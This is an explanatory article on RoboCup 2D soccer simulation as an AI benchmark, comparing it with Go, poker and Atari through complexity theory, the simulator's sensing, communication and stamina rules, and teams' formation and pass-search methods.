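# RoboCup 2D soccer, Go, poker and Atari as tests of AI: teamwork, hidden information and real time

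## The claim and the terms needed to test it

RoboCup 2D is a soccer league for computer programs. Two teams of eleven play on a simulated flat field, and a separate program controls each player. AI researchers have run the league since 1997 as a benchmark, a fixed task with a score that lets them compare systems and track progress. Each program is an agent, meaning it receives observations and chooses actions. It does this ten times a second over a match of 6,000 steps (called cycles), using noisy and incomplete information about the field around it. People who work on the league have long argued that this combination makes it a more demanding test of AI than the famous benchmark games, first chess and later Go, poker and the Atari video games.

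### From chess to Go, poker and Atari

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, which left AI without its standard problem. Chess had worked well as a test bed partly because ratings gave a simple measure of a program's strength. That same year Kitano, Asada and colleagues proposed robot soccer as the successor to chess in *RoboCup*, and listed five differences between the two games.

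| | Chess | RoboCup |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Static | Dynamic |
| Changes of state | Turn-taking | Real time |
| Access to information | Complete | Incomplete |
| Sensor readings | Symbolic | Non-symbolic |
| Control | Central | Distributed |

RoboCup's *Objective* page still has the same five rows. They describe RoboCup as a whole, including its leagues for physical robots, and don't all fit the 2D league equally well. Non-symbolic sensing means raw signals such as camera pixels, from which a robot must work out what it is looking at. Players in the 2D simulator avoid most of that work. *Disruptive innovations in RoboCup 2D Soccer Simulation League* (Prokopenko and Wang, 2016) points out that the simulator abstracts away image processing and motor breakages so that teams can concentrate on group behaviour. Distributed control is a rule of the competition. One program could move all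 eleven players, but the organisers forbade this from the start, telling entrants to "never use central control mechanisms to control a team of agents".

The constraints that still apply to the 2D league are close to the shorter list in a companion paper. *The RoboCup Synthetic Agent Challenge 97*, by Kitano, Tambe and colleagues, names real time, uncertainty and teamwork as the fundamental constraints of the domain.

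Twenty years later, Michael and Obst (2017), in *BetaRun Soccer Simulation League Team*, extended the comparison to games that AI had since mastered, namely Go, poker, Atari and the television quiz Jeopardy. The paper introduces a new 2D team and spends only a few paragraphs on the argument, which contains three claims that could each be true or false independently of the others.

One claim is that Go, poker and Atari don't require teamwork and real-time reactions at the same time. This seems accurate, since Go and poker players take turns and have no partner, and an Atari agent plays alone. But the claim leaves open how hard each demand is by itself, and whether combining them adds difficulty beyond that of the two separately, which anyone choosing a benchmark would want to know.

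Michael and Obst also assert that a soccer player has infinitely many possible actions, since every elementary action takes numerical parameters. They note that Go has more than 2 × 10^170 legal positions, but that number is finite. Such counts are weak evidence of difficulty, since naming the number closest to 0.5 is easy even with infinitely many numbers to choose from. The counts also depend on how finely the field is divided. Prokopenko and Wang quote an estimate of more than (108 × 50)^23 states in 2D soccer by the German team Brainstormers, which won the league three times. The exponent matches 22 players and a ball. That works out at about 7 × 10^85 states, far fewer than Go has. A finer grid would put soccer above Go again without changing the game.

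Michael and Obst's remaining claim is a forecast. They wrote that because AI had only just beaten human champions at Go and poker, this "could be taken as indication" that it still had a long way to go on team tasks under uncertainty. The inference assumes that soccer is a harder problem of the same kind. But a win can come late either because a game is hard or because the right method was developed late, and a newly developed method might carry over to team games quickly. Michael and Obst also concede that a soccer program need not be more complex than a Go program, since its programmers can fall back on prepared tactics.

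Researchers still make the claim. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *R2D-RL*, call robot soccer challenging because it combines partial observability, cooperation, opposition, sparse rewards and long-horizon tactics. Unlike earlier versions of the claim, theirs does not include real time.

### States, observations and policies

Testing the claim requires a few precisely defined terms. The *state* is everything about the present that affects what happens next, such as the positions and speeds of the ball and all the players. An *observation* is the information one agent receives about the state. A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to choose an action based on what it has observed so far.

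*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) gives the standard formal version for a team of *m* agents. From state *s*, the agents choose actions *a*¹, …, *a*ᵐ, and a table P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*¹, …, *a*ᵐ) gives the probability of each next state *s*′. A second table gives the expected reward, which the whole team shares. A third gives the probability that agent 1 now observes *o*¹, agent 2 observes *o*², and so on. A *local policy* maps one agent's history of observations to an action, and a *joint policy* consists of one local policy per agent. The aim is to find the joint policy with the highest expected total reward over a fixed number of steps, the *horizon*.

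*Decentralised control* means that each player's local policy can use only what that player has seen and heard. For example, player 7's actions cannot depend on something that only player 4 has seen.

In a game of *perfect information*, every player knows the full state and all past moves, as in chess and Go. Li, Zanuttini and Ventos (2025), in *The Complexity of Pure Maxmin Strategies in Two-Player Extensive-Form Games*, give a stricter definition, under which a player with perfect information can tell apart all the positions in which it must move. Any other game has *imperfect information*. Hidden cards are the usual cause, but simultaneous moves are enough. Twenty-two soccer players who all commit to an action in the same cycle are playing a game of imperfect information, even if each can see the whole field perfectly.

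*Partial observability* is a similar lack of information, defined for a single agent: its current observation does not fully reveal the current state. The agent may be able to fill in what is missing by remembering earlier observations. For example, one frame of an Atari game shows where a ball is but not which way it is moving. Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) note in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* that researchers usually treat four consecutive frames as a complete observation.

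"Incomplete information" in the 1997 table covers several problems that call for different remedies. A poker player can't see an opponent's cards and can only infer them from how the opponent behaves. A soccer player's limited view is a milder problem because the player can turn around, but it then loses sight of what was in front and has to remember it. Averaging repeated measurements reduces sensor noise if the errors are independent.

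Tao and colleagues give an example from Battleship, a game where a player fires at squares on a grid to sink ships it cannot see. In the hardest version, the program learns only whether its last shot hit. In an easier one it also gets a chart of all earlier hits and misses, and in the easiest it sees the ships. A program with good memory can do as well in the hardest version as in the one with the chart, but memory cannot, in general, make up for not seeing the ships. Tao and colleagues complain that researchers test most algorithms for partial observability on simple cases, such as added noise or masked features, which give little evidence of how an algorithm handles blocked views or an opponent's unknown intentions. By the same reasoning, a good result in poker is weak evidence of how a soccer program will play when it has lost track of the ball.

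*Real time* means that the game continues whether or not the agent has finished deciding. Chess players have a clock, but the position doesn't change while they think. The RoboCup simulator runs independently of the players' programs, and a program has a tenth of a second to take in new data, update its memory, choose an action and send it back.

### Two defenders and one attacker

A small example shows how these demands interact. An attacker runs at two defenders and goes left or right with equal probability. The defender on the side the attacker chooses should tackle, and the other should stay put. Each defender reads the direction correctly with probability 0.9, independently of the other, and the defence holds only if both do the right thing.

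If each defender follows its own reading, the defence holds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Most failures are failures of coordination, with neither defender tackling 9% of the time and both tackling another 9%. In the remaining 1%, the wrong defender tackles alone. Each defender has four fixed local policies (always tackle, always stay, follow the reading, or do the opposite), and none of the sixteen possible pairs beats 0.81.

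A single controller that moves both defenders using one reading succeeds whenever that reading is right, with probability 0.90. Adding the second reading does not help. When the two readings agree, they are almost certainly right, but when they conflict, the controller can only guess, so its probability of success is still 0.81 + 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.90. The controller's advantage therefore comes from its two players never contradicting each other, not from better information about the attacker. Separate defenders can close the gap with one shared bit if the left defender calls out "left" or "right" and the right defender follows the call even when its own reading disagrees.

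Teammates can also agree by fixing a plan in advance. If the attacker went left 85% of the time, the defenders would do better to ignore what they see and always play for the left, which would succeed just as often. Li and colleagues describe a purer case, cooperative Matching Pennies, in which two partners choose heads or tails without seeing each other's choice and win if they match. They can always win by agreeing on heads beforehand. A fixed plan does not solve the defenders' problem when the attacker is unpredictable, because the right plan depends on something each defender must see for itself.

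The defenders could also wait and each take a majority vote of three independent readings. Each would then be right with probability 0.972, and both with probability 0.945, which is better than the controller does with a single reading. This only works if the attacker stands still while they wait. Noise, separate decisions and a running clock are each manageable here when the other two are absent, and this is the best case for the combination in Michael and Obst's claim. Adding teammates makes success less likely, at least when they all depend on the same cue. With one reading each, eleven players would all read it correctly only 31% of the time.

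### What the complexity results establish

Complexity theory defines "harder" precisely. It sorts problems by how fast the time or memory they need in the worst case grows with input size. Problems in the class P can be solved in time that grows no faster than some polynomial, such as the square or cube of the input size. PSPACE puts the same limit on memory instead of time, and EXPTIME allows exponential time. NP contains problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. In NEXP, the solution may be exponentially long and the check may take exponential time. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in the class.

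Bernstein and colleagues studied how hard it is to decide, given the tables described above, whether any joint policy earns at least a given total reward. Earlier work had shown that the problem is P-complete for one agent that sees the state and PSPACE-complete for one agent with partial observations. Bernstein and colleagues proved that it is NEXP-complete for any fixed team size of two or more. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve it, and an exact method will most likely need doubly exponential time in the worst case. The result assumes that the horizon is finite and shorter than the number of states, and that the tables are written out in full.

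The proof uses a larger version of the defenders' problem. Take a floor whose number of squares is exponential in the size of the input, and a set of tiles with rules about which may lie next to which. The environment picks two squares at random and shows one to each agent, and each agent names a tile. The agents are penalised if they name different tiles for the same square, or clashing tiles for neighbouring squares. A controller that saw both squares could choose two tiles that fit and ignore the rest of the floor. Two agents that cannot communicate avoid every penalty only if both follow the same valid plan for the entire floor, and deciding whether such a plan exists is NEXP-complete. The problem is just as hard when the team collectively sees everything, which Bernstein and colleagues show by adding a third agent that observes the whole state but cannot influence anything.

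Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, interprets these results as showing that partial observability and decentralisation each raise the problem's difficulty by one complexity class. Making all observations public removes the increase due to decentralisation. Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, had proved the general form of the shared-bit trick, in which free communication reduces the team problem from NEXP-complete to PSPACE-complete, assuming messages arrive instantly and without error. If sending messages is penalised, this reduction can disappear. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, found that communication left the worst-case complexity unchanged in every class of problem they studied. RoboCup 2D players can talk, but only through a low-bandwidth channel.

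Wolfe's *Go Endgames Are PSPACE-Hard* credits Robson with proving that Go is EXPTIME-complete under Japanese rules. The survey *Go Complexities* adds that the complexity differs for other variants of the problem. Koller and Megiddo (1992) studied two-player zero-sum games, such as two-player poker, where one player's gain is the other's loss. They showed that if both players have *perfect recall*, meaning they never forget what they saw or did, an algorithm can find the strategy with the best guaranteed average result in time polynomial in the size of the game tree, the diagram of every possible course of play.

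| Problem | What counts as the input | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| One agent that sees the state | Tables covering every state | P-complete |
| One agent with partial observations | Tables covering every state | PSPACE-complete |
| Two or more teammates, each with its own observations | Tables covering every state | NEXP-complete |
| Go, Japanese rules | A position on an *n* × *n* board | EXPTIME-complete |
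| Two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall | The entire game tree | Polynomial time |

Rows in this table can be compared only if they share the same input, shown in the middle column, so the table does not rank the games with soccer at the top and poker at the bottom. Among the rows that do share an input, worst-case complexity rises from P to NEXP as partial observability is added and control is then split among several agents. This supports the RoboCup argument in a general way.

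The other rows can't be compared directly, because the complexity class depends on whether the input is the game tree or only the rules. A poker game's tree can be exponentially larger than its rules, so an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the tree may still be too slow to use. Any version of Go in which games must end is also a two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall, so it can be solved in polynomial time given the tree, and it therefore appears in two rows with different results. Li and colleagues studied this effect for games without chance moves and strategies without randomisation. Given the tree, finding the best guaranteed result takes polynomial time for a single player with perfect recall and is NP-complete for a team. Given only the rules, the same two problems become PSPACE-complete and NEXP-complete, respectively. The team problem is harder under either measure.

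These theorems also describe unlimited families of problems, while people play particular games. *GO Is Polynomial-Space Hard*, the paper by Lichtenstein and Sipser whose result Robson strengthened, covers arbitrary positions on boards of any size. It claims no relevance to play that starts from an empty board. The ordinary 19 × 19 game is finite, so a large enough table could in principle hold a winning strategy for it. Soccer is also a single task with fixed rules, and it may contain nothing as awkward as the tiled floor. The team theorem doesn't include an opponent. All of these results concern exact solutions, whereas the program that beat the world champion at Go only had to play better than the champion.

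## What a player can see, say and do in a RoboCup 2D match

A program called the match server runs a RoboCup 2D match. It holds the true state of the game, including the position and speed of the ball and every player, and how tired each player is. Each team's programs connect to the server over a network. According to *Overview*, a chapter of the manual for the official RoboCup Soccer Simulator, a team can connect up to twelve programs, one for each of its eleven players and one for a coach. Teams can build these programs however they like, as long as the programs can exchange text messages with the server. The rules for those messages determine how much uncertainty, teamwork and time pressure the game involves.

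### One cycle

Suppose a midfielder is chasing a loose ball. At the start of a cycle, the server sends the player's program a body message giving the player's stamina, speed and head angle. In some cycles, a second message lists what the player can see. The program uses these messages to update its *world model*, a running estimate of where the player, the ball and the other players are. It then chooses an action, such as a full-power dash 15 degrees to the left, and sends the command to the server. At the end of the cycle, the server applies the commands from all 22 players, moves the players and ball, checks for collisions and fouls, and begins the next cycle.

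The server does not wait for slow programs. If number 7's command is late, the player coasts, keeping only 40% of its speed from one cycle to the next, while a ball at top speed travels 3 metres in one cycle. The late command can also displace a newer one, because the server executes only one body command per player per cycle, usually the first it receives. RoboCup Soccer Simulator's *Soccer Client*, the chapter on writing player programs, warns that players on a slow network or an overloaded computer may react to outdated positions and keep turning on the spot. The body message includes a count of the commands executed so far, so a program can tell when one got lost.

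A modern processor can carry out at least a hundred million simple operations in a tenth of a second, so a player can do a good deal of calculation before the deadline, though it can't deliberate for long.

### What a player sees

The visual message is a list of objects, each with its distance and direction from the player. It does not include the player's own position, so the program has to work that out from 55 flags (counting the goals) and four lines at known places on and around the field.

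RoboCup Soccer Simulator's *Soccer Server*, the manual's main chapter, describes three widths of view. A wider view arrives less often:

| View | Width | New picture |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 60° | Every cycle |
| Normal | 120° | Every 2 cycles |
| Wide | 180° | Every 3 cycles |

These are the rules of *synchronous mode*, in which pictures arrive in step with the simulator's cycles. It has been the default since version 18 of the server, released in 2023. All three settings cover 60 degrees per cycle on average, so a player must choose between a fresh picture of a small area and an older picture of a large one. A player can also turn its neck up to 90 degrees to either side and still use its body command for that cycle. With the narrow view, number 7 could scan 180 degrees in three cycles, or spend two of the three watching the ball. Looking all the way round takes at least six cycles, during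 which an opponent at top speed runs about 6 metres.

A player also senses objects within 3 metres that are outside its view, but learns only their type. For example, it would know that there is a player behind it, but not which team that player is on.

Players also see less detail at a distance. A player can always read the shirt number of anyone in view up to 20 metres away. The probability then falls linearly to zero at 40 metres. Information about the ball's velocity becomes unreliable over the same range. Under the current settings, a player can recognise the team of anyone in view at any distance, so the usual problem is knowing that an opponent is 35 metres away but not which one.

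The visual message never includes an opponent's stamina or physical type, even at close range. The server generates 18 player types for each match, with different speeds, sizes and kicking ranges, and both teams choose from the same list. When a team changes a player's type, its own players learn the new type, but the opponents learn only which player changed. A player's type is the closest thing in the game to a hidden poker hand, and opponents can only infer it from how the player moves.

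### How the server distorts distances

By default, the server adds error to distances by rounding them. The current online manual has lost its formulas, but the older manual, RoboCup Soccer Simulator (2003), gives the rule for players and the ball:

*d*′ = Q(exp(Q(ln *d*, 0.1)), 0.1)

Here *d* is the true distance, *d*′ is the reported one, and Q(*v*, *q*) rounds *v* to a multiple of *q*. The server takes the natural logarithm of the distance, rounds it to a multiple of 0.1, converts it back to metres and rounds again to the nearest 10 centimetres.

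Take an opponent 19.5 metres away. The logarithm of 19.5 is about 2.97, which rounds to 3.0, and e³ is about 20.1. Any distance whose logarithm lies between 2.95 and 3.05 gives the same answer, so the server reports every player between about 19.1 and 21.1 metres away as 20.1 metres away. The bands grow with distance:

| True distance | Reported distance |
|---|---|
| 4.7 to 5.2 m | 5.0 m |
| 19.1 to 21.1 m | 20.1 m |
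| 38.5 to 42.5 m | 40.4 m |

The table assumes that Q rounds to the nearest multiple, although the 2003 manual defines it as always rounding up, which would shift these bands. The sample message in RoboCup Soccer Simulator's *Getting Started* lists a flag at exactly 26 metres. Flags use a finer logarithmic step of 0.01, and with that step rounding to the nearest multiple produces 26.0, whereas rounding up could produce 25.8 or 26.1 but never 26.0.

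The finer step keeps flag distances accurate to about 0.5%, compared with 5% for players and the ball. A player can therefore locate itself much more precisely than other players.

Rounding also differs from ordinary noise in that averaging doesn't remove it. If number 7 and the opponent both stand still, number 7 will receive 20.1 metres every time. A program that treats these errors as independent will therefore overestimate the accuracy of its distance estimate. Number 7 learns more when one of them moves. If the report changes from 20.1 to 22.2, the distance has just passed the rounding boundary at about 21.1 metres, so for that moment number 7 has a quite accurate measurement.

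Version 18 added a *focus point*, a spot that the player can move within its view, up to 40 metres away. The rounding error now depends on how far an object is from the focus point, which starts at the player's own position. Within 10 metres of the focus point, the error is less than a metre. Number 7 can move the focus point towards a distant teammate to get a sharper reading before passing, though this makes its reading of nearby objects blurrier.

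Version 19 added an optional model in which the error is random. As described in *NEWS*, the simulator's release notes, the server draws the reported distance from a normal distribution centred on the true one. For players and the ball, its standard deviation is

0.0125 × (distance from the player) + 0.0125 × (distance from the focus point).

For an opponent 20 metres away, the standard deviation is 0.5 metres if the focus point is at the player's own position and 0.25 metres if it is on the opponent. In the rounding model, an error spread evenly across the 2-metre band has a standard deviation of about 0.58 metres. The two models are therefore about equally noisy at this distance, but averaging reduces the random errors in the focus model. Focusing on a distant point also makes distance estimates for nearby players less accurate. If number 7 focuses on a point 25 metres straight ahead, the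 standard deviation for a player 5 metres ahead rises from about 0.13 to 0.31 metres.

### How much a player misses

Teams don't normally learn what their opponents' programs could see. Michael, Obst and colleagues (2017), in *RoboCupSimData*, modified the server to record every visual and body message that each player received, along with the true state of the game in every cycle. They used ten teams from the 2016 and 2017 world championships and played each of the 45 pairings 25 times, which produced 1,125 matches and more than 180 hours of play. Each match has one file of true positions and velocities, plus 44 files of what the players saw. Each player has two of these, one for landmarks and one for the ball and the other players. Where a player received no data about an object, that player's file has a gap, which researchers can fill from the true record.

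Michael and colleagues published the recordings without an overall figure for how much players miss, but the view settings allow a rough estimate. The matches ran on an older version of the server, which by default gave each player a 90-degree view every 150 milliseconds. If the other players and the ball were spread evenly around a player, a quarter of them would be in view at any time. A new view arrived in two-thirds of cycles, so the player would miss five-sixths of the sightings that it would get from all-round vision in every cycle.

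With any of the three current view settings, a player would receive a sixth of the possible sightings if the other players were spread evenly around it. The wide view, for example, covers half of all directions and arrives every third cycle. Actual matches will differ, since players aren't spread evenly and programs can point their view at whatever matters most. A goalkeeper facing upfield with a wide view has nearly everyone in front of it, so it receives about a third of the possible sightings.

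A missing sighting matters less than this fraction suggests, because the player remembers earlier ones. An opponent can move about 3 metres in three cycles, so its old position is still useful. The ball is harder to track because it travels more than 8 metres in the same time after a hard kick.

### What players can tell each other

A player can fill some of the gaps in its view by listening to teammates. Any player may broadcast a message of up to ten characters. Everyone within 50 metres can hear it, including opponents, but the field is 105 metres long, so a goalkeeper's message can't reach a striker at the other end.

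The server accepts 74 different characters, so a ten-character message can carry about 62 bits, enough to give three positions on the field to the nearest 10 centimetres. *CommLang* (2005) proposes a standard of the same name for fitting different kinds of information into this space. The two defenders in the earlier example needed to share only one bit, so the size of a message would not have been their problem.

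The two defenders would have trouble getting a message through, because a player hears only one message from each team at a time. If several teammates speak at once, the server picks one at random, so if all ten are in range and talking, each call has a one in ten chance of being heard. A player can use the *attentionto* command to name one player to listen to. It then hears that player's message whenever there is one, and a random teammate's otherwise. But it has to know in advance who will have something useful to say. The two defenders could agree before the match to listen to each other, and the only remaining problem would be the time a call takes to arrive. Player 7 has a harder choice, because it might need to hear from any of its ten teammates.

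The documentation is less clear about how often a player can hear a message. The current RoboCup Soccer Simulator manual gives a rate of one message from each team every second cycle, but the parameters listed beside it imply one every cycle. Each player has a separate hearing capacity for each team, with a maximum of one unit. Hearing a message uses one unit, and the capacity recovers by one unit per cycle. In the 2003 manual, a message uses two units, the capacity recovers by one per cycle and the maximum is two, which does give one message every second cycle. The current manual appears to have kept the old rate after the settings changed.

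Players can also signal by pointing an arm at a spot on the field. Teammates who can see the arm receive its direction with some noise, and pointing does not count against the limits on spoken messages. Akiyama, Dorer and Lau explain in *On the Progress of Soccer Simulation Leagues* that the league introduced pointing and the attentionto command in 2002, when it shortened spoken messages to create new research problems in communication. The organisers therefore chose these limits as part of the test, and they can change them.

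### The coach

Unlike the players, the coach receives the exact position and velocity of the ball and every player in every cycle. If it could talk freely, it could direct all eleven players, and the game would no longer test decentralised control. RoboCup Soccer Simulator's *Coach* describes the restrictions that prevent this.

The coach can send free-form messages of up to about 128 characters when play has stopped, or during a 20-cycle window after every 600 cycles of unbroken play. It can also use a standard coach language to send rules, such as telling player 5 to pass to player 11 if player 5 has the ball in the middle of the field. During play, the coach can send one message of each type every 300 cycles, and the players hear it 50 cycles (five seconds) later. By then the situation that prompted the message is usually over, so the coach can't direct individual passes, but it can still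 shape the team's strategy with advice about an opponent's formation or habits. The coach also assigns the physical types and can make three substitutions after kick-off.

### What a player can do

In each cycle a player can use one body command. The main ones each take at least one number:

| Command | What the player chooses | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Dash | Power and direction | Full effect forwards, 70% backwards, 40% sideways |
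| Turn | Angle | About 60° at most after running at top speed |
| Kick | Power and direction | Ball within about 0.7 m; up to half the power lost if it is badly placed |
| Tackle | Direction | Reaches up to 2 m ahead but may fail; no movement for 10 cycles afterwards |
| Catch | Direction | Goalkeeper only; 5-cycle wait after a failed attempt |

Turning the neck, speaking, pointing and changing the view don't count as body commands, so a player can run, look to the side and call to a teammate in the same cycle. Only some command parameters can take infinitely many values. For example, the server has rounded the direction of a dash to a whole degree since version 15.6, but the power can still be any value from 0 to 100.

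Even a simple pass takes some planning. A single full-power kick moves a stationary ball at 2.7 metres per cycle, but the ball's top speed is 3.0, so a player needs more than one kick to reach it while opponents close in. The server also adds a random error to each kick. For a standard player, a full-power kick of a stationary ball in the ideal position can be off by up to 0.1 metres per cycle in any direction, enough to send a 30-metre pass about a metre wide. The maximum error doubles in the worst case, when the ball is moving fast and is behind the player at the edge of its reach.

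Running uses up *stamina*, so whether a run is worthwhile depends on the rest of the match. A player starts each half with 8,000 units. A full-power dash uses 100, and a standard player recovers at most 45 per cycle. After about ten seconds of continuous sprinting, stamina falls below 30% of its maximum, and the player recovers more slowly and gets less acceleration from each dash. The recovery rate doesn't return to normal until the next half. A player can also recover no more than 130,600 units in total during a half. Together with the starting amount, this is enough for about 1,390 full-power dashes in 3,000 cycles, so a player that chases every ball will be slow by the end. Akiyama, Dorer and Lau date the limit on total recovery to 2009 and note that it forced teams to manage stamina more carefully.

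### What the simulator leaves out

Each player in the simulator is a circle on a flat plane, and so is the ball. Because nothing has height, a player can't lift a pass over a defender or jump for a header. Players also have no limbs and never fall over while running. Version 19 lets a player give separate dash commands to its left and right legs, but the underlying equations are those of a two-wheeled robot. The server names each object it reports, so players have no camera images to interpret.

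The server simplifies collisions by checking for them only at the end of each cycle, so a fast ball can pass through a player if the two don't overlap at that moment. The ball can travel 3 metres in a cycle and a player is only 60 centimetres wide, so a defender standing directly in the path of a shot may fail to block it.

Akiyama and colleagues describe a drawback of added realism in the 3D league, a sister league that split off in 2004. In 2007 it replaced its spherical players with simulated humanoid robots. The simulator could handle only four of them, so each team shrank from eleven players to two. Most of the effort that year went into basic skills, and coordination mattered less. The league didn't return to eleven players a side until 2012.

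## How RoboCup 2D teams coordinate and choose actions

Few teams write their players from scratch. In 2010 the Japanese team HELIOS released a new version of its basic code, a complete hand-written team known as agent2D or HELIOS-base. Prokopenko and Wang estimate that nearly 80% of the league's teams switched to it over the next few years. The code handles self-location, formations and passing well enough to play a match, and most teams compete by replacing parts of it with better ones.

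### Building the world model

A player first has to work out where it is on the field. Its distance from one flag places it somewhere on a circle around that flag. A second flag gives a second circle, which crosses the first at two points, one on each side of the line joining the flags. The first flag appears to the left of the second from one point and to the right from the other, so the player can tell which point is correct. The direction to either flag then shows which way the player is facing. According to Michael and Obst, HELIOS-base combines this kind of triangulation with numerical methods. They add that when a player sees few flags, its previous position and recent commands can improve the estimate.

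Once a player has calculated its own position, it can use the distance and direction of everything else in view to calculate where those objects are on the field. Most of the error enters at this step, because the server rounds distances to players more coarsely than distances to flags. Each rounded distance could stand for a range of true distances, and HELIOS-base assumes the middle of that range, as Sayareh, Zare and colleagues (2023) explain in *Observation Denoising in CYRUS Soccer Simulation 2D Team For RoboCup 2023*.

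Players out of view are harder to locate. For each one, the program counts the cycles since the player was last seen and guesses its position using rules of thumb. Sayareh and colleagues, who develop the team CYRUS, tried to replace these guesses with learned estimates. They ran 400 matches between their own base code and HELIOS-base, recording both the noisy positions and the true ones. They then trained two kinds of neural network to predict a player's current position from the previous five cycles of data. One was a feed-forward network, and the other was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a sequence step by step and carries information forward. The LSTM was more accurate than the feed-forward network, and both were more accurate than assuming that the player had stayed where it was last seen.

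It is hard to tell how much this helps, because Sayareh and colleagues report neither an overall error in metres nor the effect on match results. They present their results as colour maps, sorted by distance and by time since the last sighting. The maps cover only one pair of players, number 9 looking for its teammate number 5. Finding opponents matters more, and a teammate should be easier to find because number 9 knows the formation that number 5 is trying to keep. Sayareh and colleagues also warn that accuracy may fall when a team changes its formation, and that a new team has no past matches to learn from.

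### Agreeing before the match

Since players can say so little during play, they settle as much as possible in advance. *Task Decomposition, Dynamic Role Assignment, and Low-Bandwidth Communication for Real-Time Strategic Teamwork* (Stone and Veloso, 1999) calls such a set of shared rules a *locker-room agreement*. Stone and Veloso's agreement defined formations made up of roles that any player could fill, and it let players change roles or formations during the match. It also covered how to communicate over the single unreliable channel. Their team reached the semi-finals of the 1997 RoboCup, which had 29 entrants, and outscored its opponents 67–9 over six games. Because that score also depended on other skills, such as kicking, they tested the teamwork methods in controlled experiments as well.

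Players can easily coordinate on a rule that depends on the score and the clock, because they all have the same score and clock. Rules about where to stand are harder to coordinate on because they depend on the ball, and each player has a slightly different idea of where it is. FC Portugal, the champion of 2000, used situation-based strategic positioning, which ties each player's place to the situation in play and the position of the ball. HELIOS later made positioning an explicit mathematical function, which Akiyama and Noda (2008) built out of triangles to map the state of the game to a desirable position for each player.

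To make a formation, a person picks some sample positions for the ball and, for each one, drags the eleven players to where they should stand. Akiyama, Shimora and Noda, in *HELIOS2008 Team Description*, present this as a way for people who can't program to train a team. The software then joins the sample ball positions into triangles, using a Delaunay triangulation, in which the circle through the corners of any triangle contains no other sample point. When the ball is inside a triangle, each player's place is a weighted average of its places for the three corners. If the ball is at *b* = *w*₁*b*₁ + *w*₂*b*₂ + *w*₃*b*₃, with weights that add up to 1, then a player's place is

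*p* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + *w*₃*p*₃.

In *Training of Agent Positioning Using Human's Instruction*, Akiyama, Katagami and Nitta (2007) compared this method with other ways of fitting the function and found that it performed best. The fitted function is also easy to edit, since moving one sample changes only the triangles around it.

Suppose the three corners are (0, 0), (20, 0) and (0, 20), in metres from the centre spot, with the first number increasing towards the opponents' goal. The ball is really at (10, 5). This gives the corner (20, 0) a weight of one half and the others a quarter each, so number 7 should stand at (2, 12.5). But no player knows exactly where the ball is:

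| Player | Place for ball at (0, 0) | For ball at (20, 0) | For ball at (0, 20) | Its estimate of the ball | Place it chooses | Error in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, defender | (−20, 0) | (−10, 0) | (−20, 8) | (11, 5) | (−14.5, 2) | 0.5 m |
| 7, midfielder | (−5, 10) | (9, 10) | (−5, 20) | (9.6, 5.3) | (1.7, 12.7) | 0.3 m |
| 11, forward | (12, −10) | (28, −10) | (12, 0) | (9.5, 5.6) | (19.6, −7.2) | 0.5 m |

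These players stand 20 metres or more apart, so errors of half a metre don't disturb the formation. None of the three places moves more than 0.8 metres for each metre the ball moves. If the other eight places have the same limit, a player who misjudges the ball's position by a metre will be less than a metre out of place. All eleven therefore end up in compatible places without exchanging messages. This still works if two players estimate that the ball is in different triangles, because the positions for neighbouring triangles match along the edge they share.

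It stops working when an estimate is badly out of date. After a hard kick that number 11 didn't see, its estimate could be 8 metres wrong and its chosen place about 6 metres wrong. A short message can correct the estimate. If the players have agreed on a code, the ball's position and velocity together fill only about half of a ten-character message.

Formations also can't settle yes-or-no questions, such as whether a player should chase the ball. If the nearest player is supposed to chase it and two players are almost equally near, a tiny difference between their estimates can lead both or neither to go. The two defenders in the earlier example had this problem, and a smooth function of the ball's position would not have helped them.

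### Searching through passes and dribbles

The player with the ball has the most to decide. On the HELIOS team, that player searches through chains of actions, such as a pass from number 10 to number 7, then a dribble by 7, a pass to 9 and a shot. Akiyama and Nakashima (2013), in *HELIOS2012*, describe the two main components of this search. An action generator proposes passes, dribbles and shots that seem likely to succeed and predicts the position that would follow each one. A field evaluator then scores each predicted position.

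A player can choose actions by *best-first search*, which always extends the most promising option found so far. In an example from *HELIOS2018* (Nakashima, Akiyama and colleagues, 2018), the player compares two passes, scored 30 and 20, and a dribble scored 15. It takes the best, the first pass, and evaluates the receiver's options, which are a pass scored 35 and a dribble scored 25. The best chain is now two passes, with a score of 35.

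To save time, the search considers only actions with the ball, not runs by teammates or moves by opponents. The generator discards actions that would probably fail, and low-scoring options may never get extended. The search ends when it reaches a fixed limit on the number of predicted positions.

Akiyama and Nakashima varied that limit from 10 to 100,000 positions and averaged 100 games for each setting. Ten positions were too few, but results were stable from about 100 upwards. The maximum chain length also made no clear difference, even when it was set to one, which meant no search beyond the next action. A better evaluator did help. More computation would have gained little, so the tenth-of-a-second deadline was not the main obstacle, at least for this search.

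Akiyama and Nakashima suspected that the predictions were too inaccurate for longer plans to be useful, and that players kept changing their minds as a result. In 20 games against agent2D, a player holding the ball for more than one cycle changed its planned action or target in 72% of decisions. They tried multiplying the score *e* of each new plan by a penalty:

*e*′ = *e* × exp(−*k* × *distance* / (1 + *time*))

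*Distance* is how far the new target is from the old one, *time* is the number of cycles since the last decision, and *k* sets the strength of the penalty. With *k* = 1, a plan made one cycle later with a target 2 metres away keeps only 37% of its score. Setting *k* to 3 cut the rate of changes to 15%. The team then kept the ball longer against most opponents, but its goal difference got worse against most of them. Some of the changes may have been good responses to new information.

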